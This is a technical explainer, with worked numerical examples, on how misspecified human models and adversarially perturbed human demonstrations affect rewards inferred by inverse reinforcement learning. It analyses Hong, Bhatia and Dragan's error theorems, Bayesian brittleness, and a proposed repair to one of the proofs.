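# Adversarial perturbations of human demonstrations and their effect on learned reward functions

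## How does a machine infer a reward function from what a person does?

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from a record of what they do. Machine learning researchers usually call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, the algorithm is given the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended IRL to be used for teaching machines skills from examples and for finding out what a natural system is maximising.

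One reason to infer reward functions is that they are hard to write by hand. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in their primer that even a robot pushing a peg into a hole, guided by camera images, needs a fairly intricate one. Whether the inferred reward function has to be true depends on its purpose. A programmer who only wants a robot to copy an expert can accept a wrong reward function if it improves the copying, but someone who wants to know the expert's actual preferences cannot. Skalse and Abate (2024) make this distinction at the start of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) care about the preferences themselves, because they see reward inference as central to making AI systems pursue what people want.

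### A traveller at a fork

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, a reward function, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a traveller stands at a fork and wants to reach a town. The traveller is the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the learner observes. The states are the fork, an inn, the town and a storm. The mountain pass takes one day and leads to the town nine times in ten. One time in ten it leads into the storm, which ends the trip. The valley road is safe but takes two days, with a night at the inn. Reaching the town is worth 10, the storm is worth −10, and nothing else carries a reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its value for each day of delay.

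The valley road is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the pass is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. "Valley 73% of the time, pass 27%" is a policy, and so is "always valley".

### Human models

A learner that watches the traveller needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. Skalse and Abate identify three human models that most of the literature relies on.

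The oldest makes the demonstrator optimal. An optimal traveller takes the valley every time, and a single crossing of the pass contradicts the model.

The Boltzmann-rational model allows mistakes and makes costly mistakes rarer. It sets the probability of action a in state s to

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over every available action b. The number β fixes how closely behaviour follows value. At β = 0 the traveller flips a coin, and at a very large β the traveller is close to optimal. At β = 1 the formula gives the valley a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%.

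There is a theoretical case for this formula. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites earlier work in which a Boltzmann policy is optimal for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and can spend only limited effort on finding out which are good. The paper also mentions an old objection, which it traces to the economist Debreu, that the model handles irrelevant alternatives badly. If the valley road is split into two identical lanes and each counts as an action, the predicted share of trips over the pass falls from 27% to 16%, although nothing about the journey has changed.

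The maximum causal entropy (MCE) model assumes that the demonstrator also values keeping options open. An MCE demonstrator maximises discounted reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for the entropy of each choice, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. The probabilities again follow the exponential formula, with 1/α in place of β, but the values now include future entropy bonuses. Suppose two equally good roads lead from the inn to the town. The Boltzmann prediction stays at 73%, but with α = 1 the MCE model adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the value of being at the inn, which raises the predicted share for the valley to 84%. Hong and colleagues treat the two models as equivalent, which is true for one-off choices, while Skalse and Abate distinguish them. Skalse and Abate defend MCE as a model of someone who knows that mistakes happen and therefore prefers a direct train to a slightly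 faster route with connections to miss.

"Causal" means that an action may depend on the past but not on future random outcomes. This restriction corrects the earlier maximum-entropy method, which, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), gave policies credit for randomness in the environment itself and so could favour heading for unpredictable places. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses the corrected version, selecting the policy with the highest causal entropy among all those that match the expert's long-run statistics.

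### From choices to numbers

Suppose the learner is given the roads, the probabilities and the discount, but not L, the penalty the traveller assigns to a storm. The valley's value exceeds the pass's by 0.1 × L. The reward for reaching the town cancels out because the discount on the slow road happens to equal the probability of getting across the pass. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the difference in value equals the logarithm of the probability of choosing the valley divided by the probability of choosing the pass.

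The learner observes 100 trips, 73 by the valley and 27 by the pass. Since ln(73/27) is 0.99, the value gap is about 1 and L is about 10, which is correct.

This is a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the learner picks the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable. In practice it minimises the average of −log P over the recorded actions. For these 100 trips that average is 0.693 if L = 0, 0.583 if L = 10 and 0.667 if L = 20. The 95% interval for L is still wide, at roughly 5.5 to 14.4, and more trips would narrow it. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over reward functions, but Hong and colleagues study maximum likelihood because it scales better to large problems.

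The learner can estimate the size of L from how often the traveller makes mistakes. An optimal traveller would have taken the valley 100 times out of 100, and from that the learner could conclude only that L is above zero.

The learner also had to assume a value for β. With β = 2, the same 73% would imply a gap of 0.5, and L would be 5. Assuming the wrong β is a fairly harmless error. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it doesn't change the inferred ranking of policies if everything else is right.

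### What unlimited data cannot settle

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out, which is usually not the case. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Its extreme case is the reward function that is zero everywhere, which fits any optimal demonstrator because every policy is optimal under it. At the fork, the learner cannot identify the town's worth, because the traveller's choices split 73 to 27 whether the town is worth 10 or 1,000.

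Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied demonstrators whose choices include an entropy term, and showed that observing them act on the same reward under two different discount factors reduces the ambiguity. In the fork example, if the traveller is less patient, with γ = 0.8, the value of the valley drops to 8, the same as the pass, so the traveller chooses each route half the time. The gap between the two values is now 0.1 × L minus 0.1 × the worth of the town. The learner can infer from the even split that this gap is zero, which means the town is worth as much as the storm costs. The learner already knows that the storm costs 10, so the town must be worth 10.

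Much of the remaining ambiguity does no harm, because some changes to a reward function leave the ranking of policies exactly as it was:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the town is worth 20 and the storm −20, the valley still wins.
- Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced, assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Put 5 on the inn and 0 elsewhere: the traveller gains 4.5 on reaching the inn and loses 5 on leaving it a day later, which discounts to 4.5.
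- Redistribution over successor states alters the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average. Pay 9 for reaching the town over the pass and charge 1 for the storm, and the pass is still worth 8.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other. They also prove that a Boltzmann or MCE demonstrator, correctly modelled, reveals the reward function up to shaping and redistribution, so the learner recovers the whole ranking. An optimal demonstrator reveals less because, except in a trivial world with one state and two actions, there are always reward functions that have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently.

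These guarantees hold only in the environment where the machine learned. If storms became three times as common, the pass would be worth 4 under the original reward function and 6 under the redistributed one.

### When the human model is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the human model is right. Misspecification is any difference between the model and how the demonstrator really behaves, and Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will eliminate it outside very narrow domains. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes the mismatch between the Boltzmann model and actual people as a bottleneck for robots that work with humans. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) states that if a model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, IRL cannot use it to recover the correct reward from behaviour alone.

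The usual measure of the mismatch is KL divergence. If the demonstrator takes each action with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the actions, in units called nats. It is zero only when the two agree. For a traveller who splits 50–50 where the model predicts 73–27, it is 0.12 nats. Swapping p and q gives 0.11, so the order matters. Hong and colleagues put the demonstrator first, which makes the divergence infinite if the person ever takes an action to which the model gives zero probability. Given unlimited data, maximum likelihood selects the reward function that minimises this same divergence between the observed behaviour and the model's predictions.

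A policy covers many states, so Hong and colleagues use two rules to combine the differences between the demonstrator and the model into a single number. Their worst-case divergence is the largest in any state under any candidate reward function. Their weighted divergence is the average over the states the demonstrator visits, under the true reward function only, so differences in states the demonstrator never reaches don't affect it.

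### Biased, invented and dishonest travellers

Suppose the traveller dislikes storms as much as before but takes each route half the time. The learner, still assuming β = 1 and γ = 0.9, infers a value gap of zero between the routes and therefore a storm penalty of zero. A planner that relied on this estimate would treat the two routes as equal and could lose up to 1 point of true reward per trip, a loss known as regret. The error is large partly because storms happen on only one crossing in ten, so any mistake about the value gap becomes ten times as large when the learner converts it into a penalty per storm.

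Ordinary human bias could produce this split. Psychologists have found that people overestimate their control over chance, and a traveller who put the odds of a storm at 5% would value both routes at 9. People also overweight the near future, and a traveller with γ = 0.8 would value both at 8. The learner cannot tell from choices at the fork whether a traveller underestimates the odds of a storm, overweights the near future, or is indifferent to storms.

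To test a guarantee, a theorist fixes a limit on the perturbation, meaning the change in the demonstrator's policy relative to the human model, and looks for the policy within that limit that misleads the learner most. Such a perturbation is adversarial. With a limit of 0.12 nats, the most misleading policy at the fork is to take the valley 92% of the time. The learner then infers a storm cost of about 25, an error of 15, compared with an error of 10 from the biased travellers' 50–50 split.

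A demonstrator may also want the learner to be wrong. A traveller who hopes to hide a fear of storms can deliberately take the pass half the time, but scores about 0.23 points lower per trip than with their usual habits. A third party with access to the records can create the same even split without lowering the traveller's score, by deleting 46 of the 73 valley trips. Anyone who can alter people's answers can mislead a learner trained on their comparisons between outcomes in a similar way.

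The same mathematics covers all these cases because the learner's estimate depends on the behaviour, not the reasons for it. In Skalse and Abate's formulation, a rule g turns the true reward R* into behaviour, the learner assumes the rule is f, and it settles on a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). The equation doesn't include the reason g differs from f, so a bound that holds for every g within some distance of f applies whether the traveller is impatient, imaginary or lying.

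The likelihood of each case is a separate question. Biases are common, but people don't aim them at the learner, and some may do little damage. A worst-case proof shows that a misleading policy exists, but not how often anyone would follow it. Hong and colleagues think the policy in their proof is unlikely to arise in practice, because it changes the demonstrator's probabilities at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. That seems a fair point about people with no stake in the outcome. It is weaker for deceivers, whose behaviour depends on what they could gain, what they must give up to deceive, and how much they know about the learner. Someone who knows the learner's model of human behaviour can deliberately search for the worst case, although a person may not be able to act out so precise a policy.

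## Can a tiny deviation cause the largest possible error?

At the fork, a limit of 0.12 nats on the change in the traveller's habits allowed the learner to misjudge the storm penalty by 15, and a tighter limit would have allowed a smaller error. Hong and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 of their paper that tightening the limit can fail to prevent large errors when the demonstrator chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. In those cases, however tight the limit, some demonstrator within it leads the learner to an error comparable to the largest the problem allows.

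### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem's setting, the learner is given the form of the reward function but not its parameter θ, which is a number or a list of weights in some allowed set. When actions are continuous, any exact action has probability zero, so a policy specifies a probability density. The area under the density over an interval is the probability of an action in that interval. The learner estimates θ by maximum likelihood, with densities in place of probabilities. The error is the squared distance between this estimate and the true parameter.

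Hong and colleagues measure the deviation by their worst-case divergence, which takes the worst case over states and parameters but averages over the demonstrator's actions within each state. A very large discrepancy can therefore add very little to the divergence if it affects only rare actions.

The theorem also needs a condition on the data, because a very unlikely dataset can mislead even a learner whose model is perfect. Hong and colleagues require that the demonstrator "likely generates" the dataset, meaning that each recorded action is the mode (the point of highest density) of the demonstrator's policy in that state.

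Under those definitions, the theorem is that for any positive ε, there is a demonstrator whose worst-case divergence from the model is below ε, but who is likely to generate a dataset that gives the learner a squared error of at least half the largest squared distance between any two allowed parameters.

The proof works backwards from the data:

1. Take a dataset and let the learner compute its estimate. The estimate depends only on the recorded actions and the learner's model, so nothing done to the demonstrator from here on can change it.
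2. Choose as the true parameter an allowed value far from that estimate.
3. Let the demonstrator follow the model exactly, except when θ has this true value. In that case, raise the density to a great height C in a minute interval around each recorded action, and scale the rest down slightly so that the total probability is still 1.
4. Make C larger than the density anywhere else, so that the recorded actions become the modes and the dataset counts as likely.
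5. Narrow the intervals until the divergence falls below ε.

The constant of one half looks like a slip for one quarter. If D is the largest distance between two allowed parameters, then by the triangle inequality the learner's estimate must be at least D/2 away from one of the two parameters that lie D apart. Squaring that distance gives D²/4, but the line of the proof that chooses the true parameter appears to leave out the square. For example, if θ can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, then D² is 4, and a learner that estimates 0 has a squared error of at most 1, which is a quarter of D². The slip would affect only the constant, and a well-chosen dataset can produce an error larger than either fraction of D².

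### A lever with a spike

This example is adapted from the paper's appendix, with a simpler reward function. A person sets a lever anywhere from 0 to 1. The reward for setting a is θ × a, where θ lies between −1 and 1. The true θ is −1, so this person prefers low settings. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so the probability density of setting a is proportional to exp(θa). For θ = −1, the density falls from 1.58 at a = 0 to 0.58 at a = 1. For θ = +1, it rises from 0.58 to 1.58.

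The real person behaves this way too, except that when θ is −1, the density is multiplied by 10⁹ in an interval of width 10⁻¹² around 0.999, and the whole density is then rescaled to total 1.

Before the change, the person would land in that interval with a probability of about 0.583 × 10⁻¹². Multiplying by a billion gives 0.000583, so the total is 1.000583, and after rescaling the probability of landing in the spike is p = 0.000582. The divergence is

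p × ln(10⁹) − ln(1.000583) = 0.01207 − 0.00058 = 0.0115 nats,

about a tenth of the divergence of the traveller who split 50–50. It is small because the logarithm turns a factor of a billion into 20.7, and the person incurs that 20.7 only 0.058% of the time.

Now suppose the learner sees one action, 0.999. The densities at that point are:

| | θ = −1 | θ = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's model | 0.58 | 1.58 |
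| Actual demonstrator | 582 million | 1.58 |

The learner infers θ = +1, because under its model no other allowed value gives 0.999 a higher density. The squared error is 4, which is the maximum, D². Someone who knew how the person really behaves would compare the two values in the bottom row and favour −1 over +1 by a factor of about 370 million.

The large distance between parameters leads to a harmful mistake here, though it doesn't always. A machine acting on the estimate would push the lever to 1, the setting this person likes least.

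Narrowing the spike to 10⁻¹⁵ cuts the divergence to about 0.00001 nats, but the learner still infers +1. The theorem means that, under its conditions, no valid bound on the error shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

The errors can be "arbitrarily large", as Hong and colleagues describe them, only if the allowed range of parameters is wide enough, because the learner considers no values outside it. With a range of −1 to 1, it can never be off by more than 2. If θ could lie anywhere from −10 to 10 and the truth were −10, the same observation would lead the learner to +10, an error of 20. The divergence would fall to about 0.000009 nats, because someone who disliked high settings that strongly would so rarely choose one near 0.999 that making this a billion times more likely would still add little probability.

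### How often would the learner be misled?

The action 0.999 is the mode of the person's density to within a trillionth, so the dataset meets the theorem's condition. But only about one in 1,700 of the person's actions falls in the spike. A high density at a point doesn't mean that actions often fall near it, particularly when the peak is a trillionth of the range wide. A dataset of ten observations, all in the spike, would still consist entirely of modes, but the person would produce it with a probability of about 4 in 10³³.

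A learner that sees only one action is easy to mislead even without the spike. Under the model, any setting above 0.582 leads it to infer +1. A person with θ = −1 who follows the model exactly chooses such a setting 30.20% of the time, compared with 30.24% for the person with the spike. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from learning from one action. With plenty of representative data from the person with the spike, the learner would infer a value very close to −1.

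The definition of a likely dataset hides how little the person's usual behaviour changes. Without the spike, the mode is 0, and a learner that sees 0 correctly infers −1. Adding the spike moves the mode to 0.999, which flips the inference. The theorem's result comes from this shift in the mode.

The example does not give a deceiver a practical method either. To produce ten actions in the spike, a deceiver would have to hit it on almost every attempt, and a policy that does so is about 28 nats from the model, far outside any small limit. A long, precise record would also reveal the spike. Among 10,000 actions, about six would fall within the same trillionth of the range, which would practically never happen under the model.

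Hong and colleagues doubt that such a policy would arise in practice, and they call their positive result, a linear bound on the error under further assumptions, arguably the more important one. That emphasis seems right. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on worst-case divergence and modal data alone, but it doesn't show how often a real person would mislead a real learner.

### Why the actions must be continuous

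The construction works only if the interval can be made narrower, and at the fork it can't. To make the pass the traveller's most likely choice, someone would have to raise its probability from 27% to at least 50%, which requires a perturbation of at least 0.12 nats, whatever its shape.

Most real records fall between the discrete fork and the continuum, because instruments round. Suppose the learner stores the lever's position to three decimal places. The trillionth-wide spike has a probability of 0.058%, and including everything else that rounds to 0.999 brings the total to about 0.12%. Settings near the bottom of the range each have about 0.16%, so 0.999 is no longer the mode and the original example fails.

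A smaller perturbation would still work, though. Multiplying the probability of all values that round to 0.999 by about 2.7 makes 0.999 the most likely recorded value, with a deviation of only about 0.0006 nats. With ten thousand distinguishable settings, the deviation would be about a tenth of that. Rounding therefore sets a minimum deviation for the construction, but that minimum is very small on a fine instrument. It is much larger when a person chooses among a few options.

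### Bayesian brittleness

The idea of altering a distribution only where the data lie comes from statistics. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan used it to study Bayesian methods in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013), which was published in *SIAM Review* in 2015. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a distribution over possible parameters, then multiplies it by the probability of the data under each parameter and rescales the result to get the posterior. Owhadi and colleagues call inference brittle if arbitrarily small changes to the analyst's assumptions can move the posterior as far as possible.

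They begin with a case that isn't brittle. A bag holds 102 coins. One always lands heads, and the others are fair. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the coin that always lands heads is about 0.91. If an analyst miscounts the coins as 100, and the supposedly fair ones really land tails 51% of the time, the analyst still answers 0.91, while the correct figure is about 0.93. With only two outcomes per flip, small mistakes in the assumptions have small consequences.

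Their continuous example has a single observation, 0.5, on the range from 0 to 1, and a parameter θ between 0 and 1. Under the first model, a θ near 0 makes low values likely and a θ near 1 makes high values likely. The second model is nearly identical, except that it multiplies the density by 10⁻⁹ in a narrow gap around 0.5 whenever θ is below 0.999. This makes the observation almost impossible unless θ is at least 0.999. With the same uniform prior, the first model gives an estimate of 0.5 for the mean of the distribution, and the second gives an estimate close to 1. Yet the total variation distance between the models, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is no more than a constant times the width of the gap.

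Their general theorem requires only that the probability of any small region of outcomes shrink to zero as the region does. Most models with continuous outcomes meet this condition, but models of coin flips do not. However small the permitted deviation, if the measurements are precise enough, models within that deviation yield posterior estimates that span every value the prior allowed. This holds for any number of observations, whatever their values.

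Hong and colleagues turn the gap into a spike. In their appendix, they multiply the density near the observation by 10⁹ when θ is below 0.001. Both constructions change how strongly the observation favours one set of parameters over the rest, and both do so by a factor of a billion. The remaining differences are these:

| | Owhadi and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change near the data | Density falls | Density rises |
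| Who has the altered distribution | The analyst | The demonstrator |
| Who has the unaltered one | A second analyst | The learner |
| Measure of closeness | Total variation or the looser Prokhorov metric | KL divergence |
| Method of inference | Bayesian posterior | Maximum likelihood |

In the statistical version, two analysts with almost the same model reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and nothing determines which is right. In the reward-inference version, the altered distribution is the demonstrator's real behaviour, so the learner's conclusion is wrong.

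### Tuned to the data

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accepted the mathematics but disputed its relevance. Their example uses four observations, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, drawn from a bell-like distribution with θ = 0.30. An ordinary Bayesian analysis estimates θ as 0.26. Cutting notches at exactly those four points in the density for every θ below 0.99 pushes the estimate above 0.99. The remaining values of θ fit the data terribly. At θ = 0.99, the chance of four observations at or below 0.40 is about 10⁻³⁸, but the notches give every θ below 0.99 a likelihood of zero. Wallstrom and Higdon point out that nobody would know where to cut the notches before seeing the data, or believe in them afterwards.

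Owhadi and colleagues answered that worst-case analysis always means finding the assumptions that do the most damage given the data, so anyone who rejects this dependence on the data rejects worst-case analysis altogether. They also answered that notches are an extreme form of something every learner needs. A learner can learn from an observation only because different parameters give that observation different probabilities, and a perturbation exploits those differences.

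They illustrate this second point with a numerical example. Suppose an analyst wants the probability that a quantity between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.75, and knows only that its average is expected to be 0.375. Before any data, the upper limit on that probability is 0.5. If every distribution under consideration gives the data the same probability, the limit stays at 0.5 and the analyst learns nothing. If the probability of the data can vary by a factor of 2 either way from a reference value, the limit rises to 0.8. With a factor of 10, it rises to 0.99. A tolerance of 10% on each of 25 observations also raises the limit to 0.99, because the tolerances multiply.

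For ordinary human bias, Wallstrom and Higdon have the stronger argument. Someone who dislikes high settings has no reason to favour any particular trillionth of the lever's range, let alone the one the learner records. The "likely generates" condition partly addresses their objection, since Hong and colleagues' demonstrator does favour the recorded action. One could also fix the spike in advance and wait for an action to land in it, but that would take 1,700 actions on average, and the learner would see the others too.

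Owhadi and colleagues themselves describe a standard, qualitative robustness, that takes this into account. It concerns how much a perturbation changes the distribution of conclusions across all the datasets that might arise, rather than the conclusion from one fixed dataset. They note that limiting perturbations by KL divergence ensures qualitative robustness. The lever example is consistent with this, since a spike of 0.0115 nats changes the chance of inferring +1 from one observation by 0.04 percentage points.

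### Closeness at the recorded action

A guarantee for one fixed dataset is also possible, though it has a drawback. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, traced brittleness to the way Owhadi and colleagues measured closeness. They compared the two models under every parameter, but averaged the difference over all the data that might have occurred. That average can be small even when the models differ greatly at the one data point that did occur. Hong and colleagues' worst-case divergence has the same structure, with actions in place of data.

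Sprungk instead averaged the difference between two models over parameters, weighted by the prior, and required the models to be close in this sense at every possible observation. Under that measure, the posterior changes by at most a constant times the change in the model. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) notes that such stability matters whenever someone draws inferences with an incorrect model of how parameters produce data. In reward inference, that model is the human model.

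The spiked demonstrator fails Sprungk's test by a wide margin. Even if the spike appeared only when θ was in the lowest thousandth of its range, the average discrepancy at 0.999 would be around 580,000, while the densities in the learner's model are about 1.

Sprungk's constant also grows as the observed data become less probable under the prior, so posteriors that concentrate on a narrow set of parameters are more sensitive to mistakes in the model. His condition is also hard to verify. In their longer companion paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), Owhadi and colleagues object that finite data cannot establish even closeness in KL divergence. Sprungk requires closeness at every point, which is a stronger condition. A researcher could check the human model at the settings people have chosen, but would have to assume that behaviour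 varies smoothly between them.

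## When does a small deviation cause only a small error?

The person with the spiked lever habits misled the learner through a single, very rare action. Theorem 3, the more reassuring result in the paper by Hong and colleagues, concerns average behaviour instead. It requires the learner's human model to be strongly log-concave, which is a condition on how the probability of an action changes with the reward parameter θ. If the model meets it, then

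expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The error is measured as in Theorem 2, but the divergence is weighted rather than worst-case. The positive number c measures how strongly log-concave the model is.

Because the bound is linear in the squared error, the bound on the error itself grows with the square root of the divergence, and halving it requires dividing the divergence by four. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar rate for a learner that is slightly wrong about hidden states, bounding the resulting bias by a term that shrinks with the square root of the error in the learner's beliefs. A square root is steep near zero, so with c at 0.08, a divergence of only 0.0001 nats still allows θ to be off by 0.05. But the bound shrinks to zero with the divergence, which no valid bound could do under the conditions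 of Theorem 2.

### Log-concavity

The learner's model gives each recorded action a probability that depends on θ. The model is log-concave if the logarithm of that probability, plotted against θ, never dips below a straight line drawn between two points on the curve. Such a curve can't have two separate peaks. The model is strongly log-concave if the curve also bends downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −c, which rules out flat stretches too. Here the term describes how the probability of a fixed action changes with θ, whereas statisticians more often use it for the shape of a distribution over outcomes.

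On the lever, the model's log-density for setting a is θa − ln Z(θ), where Z(θ) is the area under exp(θa) between 0 and 1. The first term is linear in θ, so the curvature comes entirely from ln Z(θ), whose second derivative is the variance of a under the model. That variance is 0.083 at θ = 0 and falls to 0.079 at θ = ±1, so c is about 0.079, whichever action the learner sees.

Because of the link to variance, the guarantee is weak when the model predicts nearly the same behaviour for a whole range of rewards, since the learner then can't easily distinguish between them. At the fork, the log-probability of either route has a curvature of 0.01 × p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted share of trips through the valley. If the learner allows storm penalties from 0 to 10, the smallest curvature, c, is about 0.002. For the traveller who splits 50–50, the bound on the squared error is then 122,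 and the actual squared error is 100. If the learner allows penalties up to 50, the model predicts the valley more than 99% of the time at the top of the range, and c drops to about 0.00007. The bound on the error is then 60, which is more than the width of the range, so it guarantees nothing.

### A gridworld that violates the condition

An ordinary planning problem can violate log-concavity, as a 3×3 gridworld from Hong and colleagues does. The following walk also violates it, on a grid of the same size with rewards chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

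A walker starts in the centre square. Stepping left ends the walk with a reward of 1. Stepping right leads to the middle of the right-hand column, and from there the walker must go up to a corner worth 3θ or down to a corner worth −3θ. The parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, and there is no discounting. The learner uses the MCE model with α = 1. When every move has a certain result, that model makes the probability of a whole walk proportional to the exponential of its total reward, as Gleave and Toyer show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The predictions are:

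| | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 12% | 58% | 12% |
| Right, then up | 0.2% | 21% | 88% |
| Right, then down | 88% | 21% | 0.2% |
| Right, either corner | 88% | 42% | 88% |

A step to the right is likely at both ends of the range and less likely in the middle, so its log-probability dips between two high points.

Suppose a camera covers only the centre square, so the learner records the first step of each walk but not which corner the walker reaches. To avoid an exact tie, let the lower corner be worth −3.01θ. A walker with θ = 1 should now step right 88.11% of the time, and a walker with θ = −1 should do so 88.21% of the time. If the walker with θ = 1 also steps right 88.21% of the time, a deviation of about 0.000005 nats, the learner infers θ = −1, even with unlimited representative data. A machine acting on this estimate would go to the lower corner, where the walker's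 reward is −3.01, instead of the upper one, where it is 3.

This failure arises because two very different rewards predict almost the same observations. Unlike the spike, it doesn't depend on continuous actions, since the walker has only two options in the centre.

### The proof, and a repair

A step near the end of the printed proof of Theorem 3 is doubtful. Hong and colleagues write one term as a KL divergence at the inferred parameter, and the proof relies on this term being non-negative, as all KL divergences are. But the actions in the term come from the demonstrator at the true parameter, so it isn't that divergence and could be negative.

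Another problem is that the bound fails if "expected" refers to an average over finite datasets, because sampling noise alone can cause error. Suppose a person with θ = −1 follows the lever model exactly. The divergence is zero, so the bound implies zero error. Yet a learner that sees one action from this person infers θ = +1 about 30% of the time, and its expected squared error is at least 1.2.

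Both problems have a short fix, which is not in the paper. The fix assumes unlimited data and a convex set of allowed parameters, so any point between two allowed values is also allowed. θ* is the true parameter and θ̂ is the learner's estimate. D(θ) is the average KL divergence from the demonstrator's actual behaviour to the model's predictions at θ. L(θ) is the average of −log P under the model at θ, over the states the demonstrator visits and the actions they choose there.

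1. L(θ) equals D(θ) plus the average entropy of the demonstrator's own choices. That entropy doesn't depend on θ, so the estimate that minimises L also minimises D.
2. Strong log-concavity makes L strongly convex: L(θ*) is at least L(θ̂), plus the slope of L at θ̂ multiplied by the step from θ̂ to θ*, plus (c/2) × the squared length of that step.
3. The slope term cannot be negative. If it were, a small step from θ̂ towards θ* would lower L, and convexity guarantees that the learner could have taken that step.
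4. So (c/2) × the squared error is at most L(θ*) − L(θ̂), which equals D(θ*) − D(θ̂).
5. D(θ̂) is a genuine KL divergence, because it compares the demonstrator's real behaviour with the model at θ̂. It is at least zero, so the squared error is at most (2/c) × D(θ*).

The parts of this argument are standard. Statisticians call θ̂, the value that minimises D, the pseudo-true parameter. *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound* (2026) states that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to θ̂ under mild conditions, and requires θ̂ to be unique. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) uses the identity in step 1 and warns that θ̂ may not be the quantity a scientist wanted. Strong convexity limits how far θ̂ can be from that quantity.

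The bound can fail if the parameter set is not convex. Suppose the learner allows only θ = −1 and θ = +1 for the lever, and a person with θ = −1 chooses settings almost evenly, with a slight lean towards the high end. This person is about 0.041 nats from the model, which gives a bound of about 1.04 on the squared error. But the learner picks +1, so the squared error is 4.

In the repaired proof, the demonstrator's behaviour matters only through the divergence. The learner's model must be log-concave, but the demonstrator's rule for turning rewards into actions can have any shape, including spikes or jumps as θ changes. Whoever builds the learner can therefore check the condition and calculate c before anyone demonstrates anything, because they know the model and the allowed range. The bound also applies to a deliberate deceiver, provided that the learner has enough data to know how the deceiver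 acts on average.

### The lever with representative data

The lever model was strongly log-concave even when the learner saw 0.999 and made the largest possible error, so the learner's problem was a lack of representative data.

Suppose the learner now sees unlimited data from the same spiked person, whose θ is −1 and whose deviation is 0.0115 nats. With c at 0.079, the squared error is at most 0.29, so the estimate is off by at most 0.54. The actual shift is far smaller. The learner picks the θ whose predicted average setting matches the observed average. The spike adds a probability of 0.00058 near the top of the range, which raises the average from 0.4180 to 0.4184. Dividing that change by the variance gives a shift in θ of about 0.004, compared with a shift of 2 from the one atypical action.

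Step 4 of the proof explains the gap between 0.54 and 0.004. Only the part of the deviation that some other value of θ would explain better can move the estimate. No allowed θ predicts a spike a trillionth of the range wide, so nearly all of the 0.0115 nats remains as misfit at the learner's estimate. The deviation that moves the estimate furthest is a smooth one. A person with θ = −1 who acts as though θ were −0.47 is also about 0.0115 nats from the model, and the learner takes this behaviour at face value:

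| Behaviour of a person with θ = −1 | Divergence (nats) | Bound on squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike at 0.999 | 0.0115 | 0.29 | 0.00002 |
| As if θ = −0.47 | 0.0115 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| As if θ = 0 | 0.041 | 1.04 | 1 |
| As if θ = +1 | 0.164 | 4.13 | 4 |

So the bound is loose for the spike and nearly exact for a person who consistently acts on a different reward. If the learner has plenty of data, a deceiver would do better to shift all their choices slightly than to act strangely at one point.

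The table also shows that at 0.0115 nats, even the most misleading person leaves the learner with a negative θ, so a machine acting on the estimate would still push the lever to 0, the correct setting. The person would have to deviate by 0.041 nats to make the machine indifferent between settings.

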